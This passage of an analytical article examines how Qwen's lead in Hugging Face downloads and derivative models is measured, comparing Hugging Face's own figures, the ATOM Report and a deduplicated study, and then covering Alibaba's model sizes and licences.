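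As TNW and The AI Wire both note, Hugging Face warns in its summer report that activity on the Hub isn't a measure of market share and doesn't capture use through APIs, private installations or models that people get from other sites. In its advice to researchers, Hugging Face adds that caching and other infrastructure affect the counts, which makes them less reliable for fine-grained rankings and absolute comparisons. Qwen's lead over Google and Meta is so wide that it's reasonable to conclude from the logs that Qwen is ahead, but the absolute figure of 2.045 billion deserves less confidence.

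The counts may become harder to interpret as more of the traffic comes from AI agents, programs that search for models and fetch them with little human involvement. Hugging Face began publishing data on agents' visits in July. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up 67.8% of agent traffic in April, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. Such large swings suggest that a few heavy users or a change in one program can greatly affect the numbers. These percentages don't show what share of total downloads comes from agents.

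Hugging Face published its autumn report on 30 November. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) summarises it but gives no new download totals for Qwen, Google or Meta, so the seven-month figures remain the best basis for comparing the three. It gives counts for two American models released in August to compete with the Chinese ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had reached 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B 1.25 million. In the first seven months of the year, the Qwen family averaged about that many downloads combined every nine hours.

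## What independent researchers count

Independent researchers who study open models mostly start from Hugging Face's data, but they choose which models and downloads to include. Their totals for Qwen are therefore lower than Hugging Face's own, and in one study Qwen does not rank first.

### A selected list of language models

Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT for *The ATOM Report*, published in April and revised in May. Both work at Interconnects, and the report shares its name with Lambert's campaign for more investment in American open models, "American Truly Open Models". A large Chinese lead helps that campaign, so it matters that they publish their list of models and describe their method.

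The list covers models that take in text, with or without images, and output text. It leaves out image generators and embedding models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, because small specialised models can dominate download numbers but have little effect on progress in the field.

Hugging Face gave the researchers download histories for six organisations, including Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google, from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since early July 2025, the researchers have run a program that reads the Hub's public counters every day. The difference between two readings is the number of downloads in between.

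The older data had large, unexplained jumps, so Lambert and Brand applied an outlier filter based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of a model's daily download counts. In the usual form of this test, a day is an outlier if its count exceeds the top of that middle half by more than a set multiple of the range. They used a multiple of 2.5. If the middle half of a model's days have between 10,000 and 14,000 downloads, the range is 4,000 and the limit is 14,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 24,000. The filter would flag a day with 500,000 downloads, but not a test server that loads the model 1,000 times every day, because that traffic adds the same amount to each day's count.

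The filter may have removed many downloads. Lambert and Brand write that the models they studied had over 3 billion downloads by March 2026, but their own count by then is 2.04 billion, and they don't explain the difference. The 2.04 billion covers all developers, and its closeness to Hugging Face's seven-month total for Qwen is a coincidence. Praas and colleagues, who used unfiltered data, counted more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 alone. The filtered count has only 476.0 million for all Llama models up to March 2026.

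Alibaba's claim that the whole Qwen family had reached 1 billion Hugging Face downloads by 21 January is plausible, because small Qwen2.5 models alone had more than 750 million unfiltered downloads in 2025. The claim looked too high next to an estimate of about 790 million, but that estimate comes from a partly filtered series.

### When Qwen took the lead

By the end of August 2025, Qwen had 325.4 million cumulative downloads in the ATOM count and Llama had 323.7 million. Lambert and Brand say Qwen overtook Llama in September, but their monthly labels refer to the first day of the month. The gap was only half a percent, so a different filter could easily move the date.

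Over the next six months, Qwen added 617 million downloads, or about 103 million a month, while Llama added about 25 million a month. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads, nearly twice Llama's total.

Chinese models as a group passed American ones slightly earlier, in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen accounted for about 82% of the Chinese total. Without Qwen, Chinese models would have had about 208 million downloads, far fewer than the American ones.

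Lambert and Brand report that downloads of Chinese models grew 11.9-fold in the year to March 2026. Some of that growth may come from a change of method, because they filtered only the older data and the March 2026 total is mostly unfiltered. The same change affected downloads of American models, which grew 4.1-fold, so it probably doesn't explain why Qwen grew faster.

Qwen had led Llama for nearly a year when Alibaba made its claim in August 2026. At the start of that year, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* said that overtaking Qwen in overall adoption in 2026 "looks impossible".

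In February 2026 Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice the 71.2 million of eight other leading developers combined. When Lambert and Brand made the same comparison for December, the eight were Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. They did not include Google, which had more downloads than Meta in Hugging Face's August figures.

### Why February was so far below the Hub's average

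The 153.6 million downloads in February are little more than half of Qwen's monthly average of 292 million on the Hub from January to July. The outlier filter can't explain the difference, because it doesn't apply to data from 2026. February's shortness explains a little of it. At the same daily rate, a month of average length would have had 166 million downloads, still 126 million below the average.

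The rest must come mainly from growth after February and from Qwen models that aren't on the ATOM list, such as embedding models and image generators. For growth alone to account for it, Qwen's downloads would have had to rise by about 26% every month and reach roughly 525 million in July. That looks unlikely because monthly downloads were roughly flat until February, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Qwen had 87.5 million downloads in December and averaged 94 million in the other four months from September to January.

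MoClaw's monthly figure of 399.4 million is doubtful, but it can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gap comes from growth and how much from the missing models. If it refers to July, and downloads rose in a straight line, the Hub's figure for February was about 220 million. Growth would then explain about 72 million of the gap and the missing models about 54 million. This is only a guess, since downloads rarely rise in a straight line.

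In August 2026 the researchers introduced a free dashboard, described in Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*. It updates counts of downloads and derivatives every day, by country and by organisation. Like the report, it uses Hugging Face's data.

The revised report also lists the ten most-downloaded models in each size class as of 23 May 2026. Of these, 27 are Qwen models, with about 1.32 billion downloads in total. The 15 Qwen models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for 88% of those downloads. One of them, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, which reads images as well as text, had 206.8 million, nearly as many as all of Meta's models combined in Hugging Face's seven-month count.

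### Comparing models of the same size

Small models attract so many downloads that a company can climb the rankings just by releasing more of them. The Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, corrects for this by comparing a model only with others of similar size at the same age. Lambert and Brand define it as

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

where *D* is the number of downloads that model *m* has *t* days after its release, and *C*₁₀ is the tenth-highest number at that age among leading models in the same size class, *b*. There are seven size classes and seven ages, from 7 to 365 days. A score above 1 means that the model is doing better than the tenth-placed model did.

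Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The cutoff for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters was 500,000, so it scored 2.4 million / 500,000 = 4.8. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is about a hundred times larger, had 2.2 million downloads at the same age. It scored higher, at 10.1, because the cutoff for its size class was only about 218,000.

Scores on the Relative Adoption Metric depend heavily on the baseline. The first version, published in January in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026), divided downloads by the median of the top ten. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 43 for its first week under that version and 19.19 under the revised one, with the same downloads. Interconnects still uses the metric and in September 2026 listed GLM-5.3 at 3.39 after seven days, a score that can't be compared directly with one from January.

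The Qwen3.5 models in the revised report scored between about 4 and 12 at every size and age listed, so Qwen's popularity isn't limited to very small models. But some large competitors scored higher. GPT-OSS 120B still scored 20.31 after 180 days, and GLM-5 scored 20.21 after 30. DeepSeek had 47% of tracked downloads for models with more than 250 billion parameters. Lambert and Brand found that very large models were the only class in which Qwen had no clear lead. Qwen was strongest in models below 10 billion parameters, where it had 44% of downloads. Those models accounted for about three-quarters of all tracked downloads.

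### Counting each user once a day

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and counts at most one download per user, per model, per day to limit repeat counting. It excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, or 2.2 billion.

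The rule can greatly reduce the count of automated downloads. The invented delivery company's 4,700 monthly downloads would fall to 30 at most if Hugging Face recognised its machines as one user.

For their main rankings, Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because old models that software loads automatically would otherwise dominate the results. Their example is vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeats the analysis with other age limits. The main trends stay the same with a six-month limit, but BERT and other old models take up much more of the ranking when there is no limit.

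On this count, Qwen came fourth among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 4.6% of downloads, behind the accounts lmstudio-community (16.4%), DeepSeek (9.6%) and comfy (5.4%). lmstudio-community and comfy repackage other developers' models, so some of their downloads are probably of Qwen models. But that doesn't explain why DeepSeek's own account had about twice as many downloads as Qwen's.

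Repeated downloads probably explain why counts of Qwen downloads differ so much. Longpre and colleagues count each user once a day, but the public dashboard that accompanies their study includes repeats. A dashboard table in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* shows about 6.1 billion downloads in 2025 alone for models in their first year, nearly three times the 2.2 billion they counted for all models over five years. Small Qwen2.5 models had 750 million downloads on the dashboard, about 12% of the 6.1 billion. With repeats removed, all Qwen models together had 4.6%. The two periods only partly overlap, but removing repeats seems to reduce Qwen's share more than most developers'.

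This is the best evidence against treating Qwen's lead in downloads as a lead in users, but the data end in August 2025, just as Qwen was passing Llama in the ATOM count. Qwen's downloads have grown a great deal since. A deduplicated figure for 2026 would test its lead much better than another raw total.

### How concentrated downloads are

Longpre and colleagues also asked whether a few developers received most of the downloads. They used two indices from economics. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares:

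HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The HHI is 0.1 if ten developers each have a tenth of the downloads, and 1 if a single developer has all of them. The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all participants. It is the average difference between two participants' downloads, divided by twice the average number of downloads per participant. It is 0 if everyone has the same number and close to 1 if one participant among many has nearly all of them. The HHI can be high when the Gini coefficient is low. If only two developers exist and each has half the downloads, the HHI is 0.5 but the Gini coefficient is 0.

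In 2021 the HHI, a measure of concentration, was between about 0.3 and 0.6 for developers and countries. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Concentration then fell as thousands of individuals and small groups published their own versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to the growth of Chinese models and developers.

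Qwen contributed little to that rise by August 2025. The published shares of the ten largest developers imply an HHI between 0.046 and 0.057 for the final year, about what 18 to 22 developers of equal size would produce. Qwen's 4.6% share adds only 0.002. In the ATOM count, which covers only language models and counts repeat downloads, Qwen had 46% of downloads by March 2026 and Llama had 23%. Those two shares alone give an HHI of about 0.27. Qwen dominates recent language models, but downloads across the whole Hub are much less concentrated.

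### China's share and America's

Estimates of national shares vary even more. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year. A daily.dev summary of the report, *China is winning the open source AI race*, gives the period as February 2025 through February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%.

| Source | Period | China | United States | What it counts |
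|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024–August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | New models, one download per user per day |
| The Decoder | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | Models in their first year, repeats included |
| Hugging Face; daily.dev for the US | February 2025–February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | Downloads on the Hub |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023–March 2026 | 56% | 35% | About 1,500 language models, partly filtered |

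The shares in the top row are low partly because unaffiliated users and international online groups together accounted for 57.6% of downloads. If one of those groups repackages a Qwen model, downloads of that version don't count as Chinese. The Decoder attributed the 44% figure to the study, but the study's figure is 17.1%.

China leads in all four sources, but only for recent downloads or recent language models. In the all-time ranking by Longpre and colleagues, which runs to about the end of summer 2025, American organisations had 27.5% of downloads and Chinese ones 6.3%.

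### One set of logs

These counts use different rules, but all show that Chinese models overtook American ones in 2025 and that Meta lost its lead. A convenient choice of models or a mistake in one calculation is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But every count depends on Hugging Face's logs, so the researchers can't correct for anything the logs miss, such as downloads from ModelScope.

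Reading the counters every day doesn't provide a second measurement, because Hugging Face produces those counters too. Qwen3.5-4B's all-time total fell in June, so subtracting the earlier reading from the later one would have given a negative number of downloads.

The researchers also know one another. Four of the nine people who wrote *Economies of Open Intelligence* work at Hugging Face, and the same four wrote the company's spring report. They thank Lambert and Brand for their guidance, and Lambert and Brand thank Hugging Face for private data. Such ties are normal in a small field and don't make the results wrong, but four similar findings are weaker evidence than four separate measurements would be. Still, none of the counts relies on download figures from Alibaba, which is an advantage in checking its claim.

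## How many models are built on Qwen

Outsiders can check the number of derivative models more easily than the number of downloads, because each model has a public page. Alibaba says developers have made more than 300,000 models from Qwen, while Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its August 2026 report. Qwen ranks first by either count. The counts appear to differ mainly because Alibaba and Hugging Face accept different models as derivatives, and most of Qwen's lead appears to consist of adapters.

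### How the Hub records descent

The Hub relies on uploaders to name a model's parent in the `base_model` field, then infers how the two are related. Uploaders can override the inferred relationship with a second field, `base_model_relation`, according to Hugging Face's guide to model cards. The Hub turns the parent and relationship into searchable tags, such as `base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen2.5-1.5B`.

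The software security company Endor Labs includes that tag in its catalogue entry for one of Qwen's own chat models. Alibaba makes a chat model by training a base model further, so its own releases can be derivatives too. These releases are too few to affect the total much.

Chains of derivatives matter more, because counting both direct and indirect descendants of Qwen requires tracing the links upward from every model. If one link is missing, the count leaves out every model below it.

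Some links are missing because the `base_model` field is optional. In 2024 julien-c, a Hugging Face employee, asked bartowski, who publishes GGUF conversions, to fill it in (*Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*), and bartowski promised to do so from then on. In *Add metadata and improve model card*, another employee, nielsr, proposed the same correction for a model tagged "qwen3". Without it, a search for models derived from Qwen would miss that model, but a search for the tag would find it.

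Entries can also be wrong. Training software often fills in the model card automatically, and one adapter on the Hub in August 2026 had a path beginning `/cache/models/` as its parent. That path is a folder on somebody's machine, so nobody else can follow the link. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) tried to map how the Hub's models are related. Its dataset has no parent for some models and contains 11 different values for the type of relation, although Hugging Face's guide lists four.

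These errors probably lower the count more than they raise it. Uploaders can easily forget to fill in the field, and few have a reason to name a false parent.

### Why Alibaba's count is twice as high

Hugging Face's figures are the best evidence on the gap between narrow and broad counts of Qwen derivatives. In March 2026 it reported more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model that tags Qwen. The broad count was about 1.77 times the narrow one. If that ratio still held in the summer, the narrow count of 151,448 would correspond to a broad count of about 268,000.

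Alibaba's earlier figures also look like broad counts. Alibaba Cloud claimed more than 180,000 derivatives on Hugging Face at the end of October 2025. Working back from 151,448 at about 195 new derivatives a day gives a narrow count of about 98,000 for that date. Multiplying that by 1.77 gives 174,000, close to Alibaba Cloud's number. A broad count would also explain why Hugging Face's count in August 2026 was lower than the figure Alibaba Cloud gave for the same site ten months earlier.

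According to Fortune's (2026) paraphrase of the August statement, Alibaba credited Qwen's "ecosystem" with the derivatives, a word that could fit a broad count. One advantage of a broad count is that it includes models like the one nielsr corrected, which may descend from Qwen. But it can also include models that don't, since a developer could take Qwen's published design, train new parameters from scratch and end up with the same tag.

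A broad count of 268,000 is still about 32,000 short of Alibaba's figure, and models on ModelScope could make up the difference. ModelScope had a little over 170,000 models from all developers in April, so about one in five would have to be Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face hadn't counted. That share is high compared with about one in twenty on the Hub, but possible on a site that Alibaba backs. ModelScope is very unlikely to explain the whole gap of nearly 150,000, because almost nine in ten of its models would have to be uncounted Qwen derivatives. Alibaba has not published a ModelScope figure, so there is no direct evidence of how much ModelScope contributes.

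Long chains could also explain some of the gap, especially those that run through Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models. Someone who trains an adapter on Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model normally names Unsloth's repository as the parent, so the adapter falls under Unsloth in a count by direct parent. Many of Unsloth's builds extend the Qwen ecosystem, according to the Hugging Face passage quoted by Constellation Research.

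Google ranked second with 82,506 derivatives and Unsloth third, so Unsloth had fewer. Even if all of Unsloth's derivatives descended from Qwen, adding them would bring the total to less than 234,000. Many of them probably carry a Qwen tag, in which case the estimate of 268,000 already includes them.

Timing explains little of the gap. Hugging Face's count runs to about the end of July and Alibaba made its claim in mid-August, but two weeks of growth would add only about 3,000 models. A broad definition is therefore the best-supported explanation for most of the gap, and ModelScope is a plausible source of the rest.

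### Qwen's lead is mostly adapters

Qwen had more derivatives than any other model family by mid-2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. In August 2026 it had 151,448, which was 1.8 times Google's 82,506. It also had 2.6 times as many as all Meta models and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone, which implies about 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. Qwen therefore had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined, which had roughly 141,000. Alibaba's figure of 300,000 is 3.6 times Google's 82,506, but the two aren't comparable because Alibaba's is a broader count.

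An earlier snapshot of the Hub's records divides the derivatives by type. It lists Meta's models under two names, "meta" and "facebook", which the table combines.

| | Adapters | Full fine-tunes | Quantized | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 1,761 | 134,553 |
| Google | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 218 | 74,703 |
| Meta | 14,849 | 33,112 | 4,028 | 945 | 52,934 |

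Adapters made up 70% of Qwen's derivatives, full fine-tunes 21% and quantized versions 7%. The snapshot shows no merges for any developer, so it either omits them or includes them in "other".

Qwen's lead comes almost entirely from adapters. Excluding them, Qwen had about 40,200 derivatives, Meta 38,100 and Google 35,800. Both American companies had more full fine-tunes than Qwen.

Adapters are a normal way to fine-tune a model with billions of parameters, so using one doesn't mean that a developer has only a casual interest in Qwen. Google and Meta also published many small models before adapters became common, and people could afford to retrain those completely. Fine-tunes of those models have been accumulating since before Qwen's first weights came out in 2023. Among models made in the past two years, Qwen's lead is probably larger than the table suggests.

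An adapter is a small file that takes little compute to train, and one person can publish dozens while testing different settings. The Hub counts each repository as a derivative, so part of Qwen's lead may come from developers who publish many versions of the same experiment. The snapshot doesn't show how many people were involved.

Developers had built on 271 different Qwen models, with an average of about 500 derivatives each. Alibaba had released nearly 400 open models by January, so many had no recorded derivatives. The AI Wire attributes Qwen's popularity as a base to its steady releases, range of sizes and Apache 2.0 licences. The range of sizes probably matters because a student with one graphics card and a company with a rack of them can both find a model they can train.

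### About 200 new derivatives a day

Hugging Face says Qwen gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. The Hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models in the same period, or about 2,500 a day. Qwen derivatives made up about one in thirteen of the models added but one in twenty of all models on the site, so their share was still rising.

The autumn report, which Hugging Face published on 30 November, provides a check on that rate. 凤凰网 gives its count as more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives. There are 122 days between the end of July and the end of November, so the earlier rate predicts:

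151,448 + 122 × 180 = 173,408

151,448 + 122 × 210 = 177,068

Both results fit "more than 170,000". If Hugging Face actually took the count at the end of October, 92 days after the summer figure, the same rate gives about 168,000 to 170,800, which also fits. The rounded figure is consistent with growth slowing to about 152 a day, but it shows no sign of the faster growth one might expect after Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August.

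Both figures in the March report probably date from about January. If the count of 113,000 had been current on 17 March, Qwen would have needed about 280 new derivatives a day to reach 151,448 at the end of July. At 180 to 210 a day, it passed 113,000 sometime between the end of December and the end of January. KrASIA, crediting Hugging Face, was already reporting more than 200,000 derivatives on 22 January, which matches the broad count in the March report.

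Hugging Face concludes from the steady growth that adoption doesn't depend on individual launches and that Qwen has become part of developers' default workflow. Alibaba's frequent releases could also explain the steady growth. Engagement with an open model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to research that Hugging Face cites in its March report. If one model's peak begins before the last one has faded, the total could look steady even if developers move on quickly each time. A breakdown of new derivatives by the age of their parent model would help to separate the two explanations.

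### GGUF conversions and who makes them

Volunteers and small companies make nearly all the Qwen files that people run on their own laptops. By the summer there were 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the Hub, and Qwen had published only 54 of them. Most of the ten largest model families likewise have few official GGUF versions, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer report.

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises developers to link quantized versions to the original model through `base_model`, so every version linked this way counts as another derivative. If five people quantize the same Qwen model and link their versions to it, Qwen gains five derivatives with nearly identical contents.

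The count of 28,531 GGUF conversions seems to contradict the snapshot, which has only 9,564 quantized versions of Qwen. GGUF is only one of several formats for quantized models, so the quantized total should be larger than the GGUF count. Growth since the snapshot can't explain the gap of about 19,000, because Qwen's derivatives of all types rose by only about 16,900 between the snapshot and the summer report.

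The most likely explanation is chains of derived models. Many GGUF files contain somebody's fine-tuned version of Qwen and name that version as their parent. A count of everything with Qwen in its ancestry or tags would include these files, but a count of quantized versions made directly from Alibaba's models would exclude them. The Hub's labels may also contribute, because a repository that contains both a newly trained model and GGUF copies of it could count as a fine-tune.

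The snapshot also omits Unsloth from its list of the twenty largest sources, although Hugging Face ranked it third in August. Whoever compiled the snapshot may have credited models built on Unsloth's versions to the original developers. That would explain why the snapshot lists 38,818 derivatives under "meta", while the later report implies only about 32,000 for Llama. The snapshot is therefore more useful for comparing types of derivative than for measuring growth.

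GGUF publishing has sped up across the whole site. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue (2026), reported in *Local AI is having its moment!* that the Hub had 176,000 public GGUF models on 10 May 2026. Developers added about 5,100 a month from October to February and about 9,200 a month in March and April. If they kept up that pace, the Hub had around 200,000 by the end of July, and about one in seven were conversions of Qwen.

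The summer report puts growth in repositories that declare the GGUF library at 464% over seven months, while Delangue's numbers imply growth of only about 40% over the same period. Most of the 464% must therefore come from uploaders labelling their models better or from a different definition, rather than from new models.

Qwen's GGUF versions get 39.6 million downloads a month, nearly twice the figure for Google's Gemma and more than five times the figure for Llama. A count by publisher leaves nearly all of these downloads out of Qwen's total. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a review of fifteen summer releases, counts this way and states that the 4.3 million downloads it reports over 30 days come from "canonical repos only", meaning the developers' own.

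If Hugging Face's totals for Qwen and Google both leave out GGUF conversions, including them would raise Qwen's monthly average from 292 million downloads to about 332 million, and Google's from 60 million to about 80 million. Qwen's average would then be about 4.1 times Google's, down from 4.9 times, because the conversions would increase Google's total by a larger percentage. This estimate is rough, since some of Google's GGUF files may be official ones that its total already includes.

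A user with an ordinary laptop depends on somebody having converted the model she wants to a size that fits in the laptop's memory. Hugging Face calls the independent publishers who do this intermediaries, and says they now steer a meaningful part of what typical users can run. Alibaba benefits from this work without paying for most of it, but it can't see the downloads as easily as those from its own repositories.

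### How much a derivative proves

A derivative can be better evidence of commitment than a download, because somebody had to make it. The email sorter's developer, for example, probably wouldn't have trained and published a model she didn't intend to use.

Many derivatives take far less work. A script can convert a model to GGUF without anyone choosing that model, and Delangue attributes the rise in new files partly to automated conversion. Training programs can upload a new version after every run. AI agents created about one in seven of the Hub's new repositories in September, although that figure includes datasets and apps as well as models.

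Most models on the Hub also attract little interest, and 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. If the same share applied to Qwen's derivatives, only about 22,000 of the 151,448 would have reached 200. Even that is a low threshold, since a single test server can produce 200 downloads in a few days.

The 85.6% figure is much higher than the one Hugging Face gave in March, when it put the share of models below 200 downloads at about half. Growth can't account for the increase, because even if every model added in 2026 had stayed below 200, the share would have reached only about 59% by the end of July. Hugging Face must have counted differently in the two reports. Applying the March share to Qwen would leave about 76,000 derivatives with at least 200 downloads, more than three times as many as the 85.6% figure implies. Neither share is specific to Qwen, so the real number could also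 lie outside this range.

Interconnects counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, to remove the least-used models. At the start of 2026, it still found that people fine-tuned Qwen more than any other family. This is useful evidence that Qwen's lead doesn't come only from abandoned uploads. But the threshold is very low, since a model passes if its own developer loads it six times for testing.

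A higher bar would exclude some useful models, though. A hospital might rely on a model every day to sort its records, even if no one outside the hospital is interested in it.

Automated uploads, duplicates and abandoned experiments make the number of derivatives a poor estimate of how many developers are committed to Qwen. Qwen's ranking is more reliable because such uploads also affect Google's and Meta's totals, although perhaps not equally. Hugging Face could test Qwen's lead more directly by publishing, for each model family, how many accounts have made a derivative and how many of those derivatives other people have downloaded.

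## Which models Alibaba releases, and under what licences

Alibaba's open Qwen models range from about half a billion to 2.4 trillion parameters, and the small ones account for most of the downloads. Analysts usually attribute Qwen's lead to this range of sizes, Alibaba's frequent releases and its permissive licences, though other companies share some of these advantages and have far fewer downloads.

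### What the 460 models are

According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, Alibaba counts more than 460 Qwen models across Hugging Face and ModelScope. That figure almost certainly counts each variant separately, because Alibaba gives each one its own repository. Its researchers must have trained far fewer models from scratch.

The main recent generations are Qwen2.5 (September 2024), Qwen3 (April 2025), Qwen3.5 (February 2026) and Qwen3.8 (summer 2026). Alibaba leaves older models online when it releases a new generation, so people keep downloading them. The generation numbers only loosely indicate a model's design. Qwen's Hub page for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has the label "qwen4_exp", which suggests Alibaba was already testing the Qwen4 design in that model.

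Most generations include models for several kinds of work. Spokes Wiki's *Qwen (Alibaba)*, an anonymous reference page, lists models for reasoning, coding and audio, vision models in four sizes from 3B to 72B, and "omni" models that take in text, images, video and sound. Alibaba also publishes embedding models. The family supports 119 languages, according to China Daily (2026). A profile of Qwen published by the World Internet Conference (2025), apparently in Alibaba's own words, calls this breadth a "full-scale, full-modality" strategy.

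The models need very different hardware. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Qwen3.8-27B takes up 54 gigabytes, although Alibaba says a quantized copy can run on a laptop. The flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. It takes up about 4,800 gigabytes, so running it at that precision requires several servers full of AI chips.

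A model's name doesn't always give its full size. Qwen's Hub page for Qwen4-35B-A3B lists 57 billion parameters. The difference probably comes from two components that TechNode mentions beyond the 35 billion. One is "n-gram embeddings" (lookup tables for short runs of tokens), and the other is a part that predicts several tokens at once. At two bytes per parameter, the complete files would take up about 114 gigabytes instead of the 70 that the name implies.

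### One generation, dozens of repositories

Qwen3 came in eight sizes. Six were dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and ranged from 0.6B to 32B. The other two, 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B, were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger one uses 8 of its 128 expert blocks at a time, according to VentureBeat, so about 22 billion parameters are active.

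Alibaba usually publishes both a base version of a model, which continues the text it receives, and a chat version, which is trained further to follow instructions. It also publishes quantized copies. One common format, FP8, stores each parameter in one byte instead of two, which shrinks the 235B model from about 470 gigabytes to about 235.

In July 2025 Alibaba also began to split the chat versions into "instruct" models, which answer immediately, and "thinking" models, which first write out their reasoning. It released new coding models that month too. All of these models had Apache 2.0 licences (Willison, 2025).

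In a simplified example, eight sizes, each with a base version, a chat version and one quantized copy, would make 24 repositories. If three of those sizes later got an instruct and a thinking version, each with its own FP8 copy, that would add 12 more, for a total of 36. The real number is different because Alibaba didn't publish a base version at every size and made several quantized copies of some models. Coding, vision, speech and embedding models add more.

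Other publishers also add their own copies. Qwen published the main Qwen3.8-Flash-Next repository and an FP8 copy, and Unsloth published a GGUF copy as *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*. A download total for Alibaba's own account would include only the first two.

Extra repositories increase the number of models, but they don't necessarily increase downloads, because a developer who chooses the FP8 copy usually doesn't need the original. Splitting a model into more variants raises Alibaba's download total only if it attracts people who would otherwise have used something else, or leads users to try several variants.

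### Small models bring in the downloads

Hugging Face's summer report shows how much labs differ in the sizes that people download:

| Lab | Share of its 2026 downloads from models above 70B parameters |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | nearly all |
| Moonshot | 88% |
| DeepSeek | 55% |
| Zhipu | 39% |
| Nvidia | 14% |
| Meta | 9% |
| Google | almost none |

These shares are of very different totals. In the first seven months of 2026, Moonshot had roughly 37 million downloads and Meta had 227 million. That works out to about 33 million downloads of large models for Moonshot and 20 million for Meta. Qwen would match Moonshot's 33 million if large models made up only 1.6% of its downloads.

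According to The AI Wire, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is one of the labs that now publish almost nothing below 70B parameters. But 61% of its downloads came from models of 70B or smaller, so most people who download a Zhipu model are probably choosing an older one.

Qwen's downloads also come mainly from small models, many of them old. In December 2025, five Qwen3 models had more downloads than all the models that Interconnects tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. The five were Qwen3-0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 4B-Instruct-2507, an update of the 4B model. The first four had been available for about eight months.

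Interconnects doesn't give download counts for the five models, but together they had fewer than 87.5 million downloads that month, the total for all the Qwen models on its list. The comparison also favours Qwen, because Moonshot and MiniMax hardly compete in small models, and Google, which does, isn't among the six.

In 2026, small models still dominated Qwen's downloads in the ATOM count, and Qwen3-0.6B was among the Hub's ten most downloaded models in July, more than a year after its release.

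As of the start of 2026, large models were Qwen's weak point. Interconnects found that four large DeepSeek models, versions of V3 and R1, had far more downloads than any of Qwen's large models. It also reported that many American startups, such as the coding company Cursor, fine-tune large Chinese models for their own products. A startup may download a model once and then use it to serve many customers, so large models probably matter more to businesses than their small share of downloads suggests.

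### Licences

Hugging Face tracked 178 Chinese models released in 2026 with more than 20 billion parameters. eWeek reported that 59% had an Apache 2.0 licence and 22% had an MIT licence. Almost none banned commercial use. Among American models of that size, 29% had one of these two licences.

That comparison probably exaggerates the practical difference, because a licence can be permissive without being Apache 2.0 or MIT. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for example, is released under OpenMDW-1.1. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, describes it as open for commercial use without material restrictions.

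Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for many of its models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B, but not for the Qwen3.8 flagship. The page that Qwen published for that model on the Hub lists a licence of its own, "qwen3.8-max". *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as similar to the MIT licence, with added conditions for large users:

- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, has to credit the model.
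- A company that offers the model as a service, or builds a coding assistant on it, needs a separate licence once that business brings in more than $50 million a year.

The downloadable flagship also lacks some features of the version that Alibaba runs itself. It can't read images, and its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is smaller than the full 1 million tokens. The downloadable version of the smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, has all of that model's features.

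Qwen3.8-Flash-Next comes under another custom licence, "qwen-community-1.0". Alibaba's FP8 copy and Unsloth's GGUF copy both list it, so the terms still apply when someone else converts the model.

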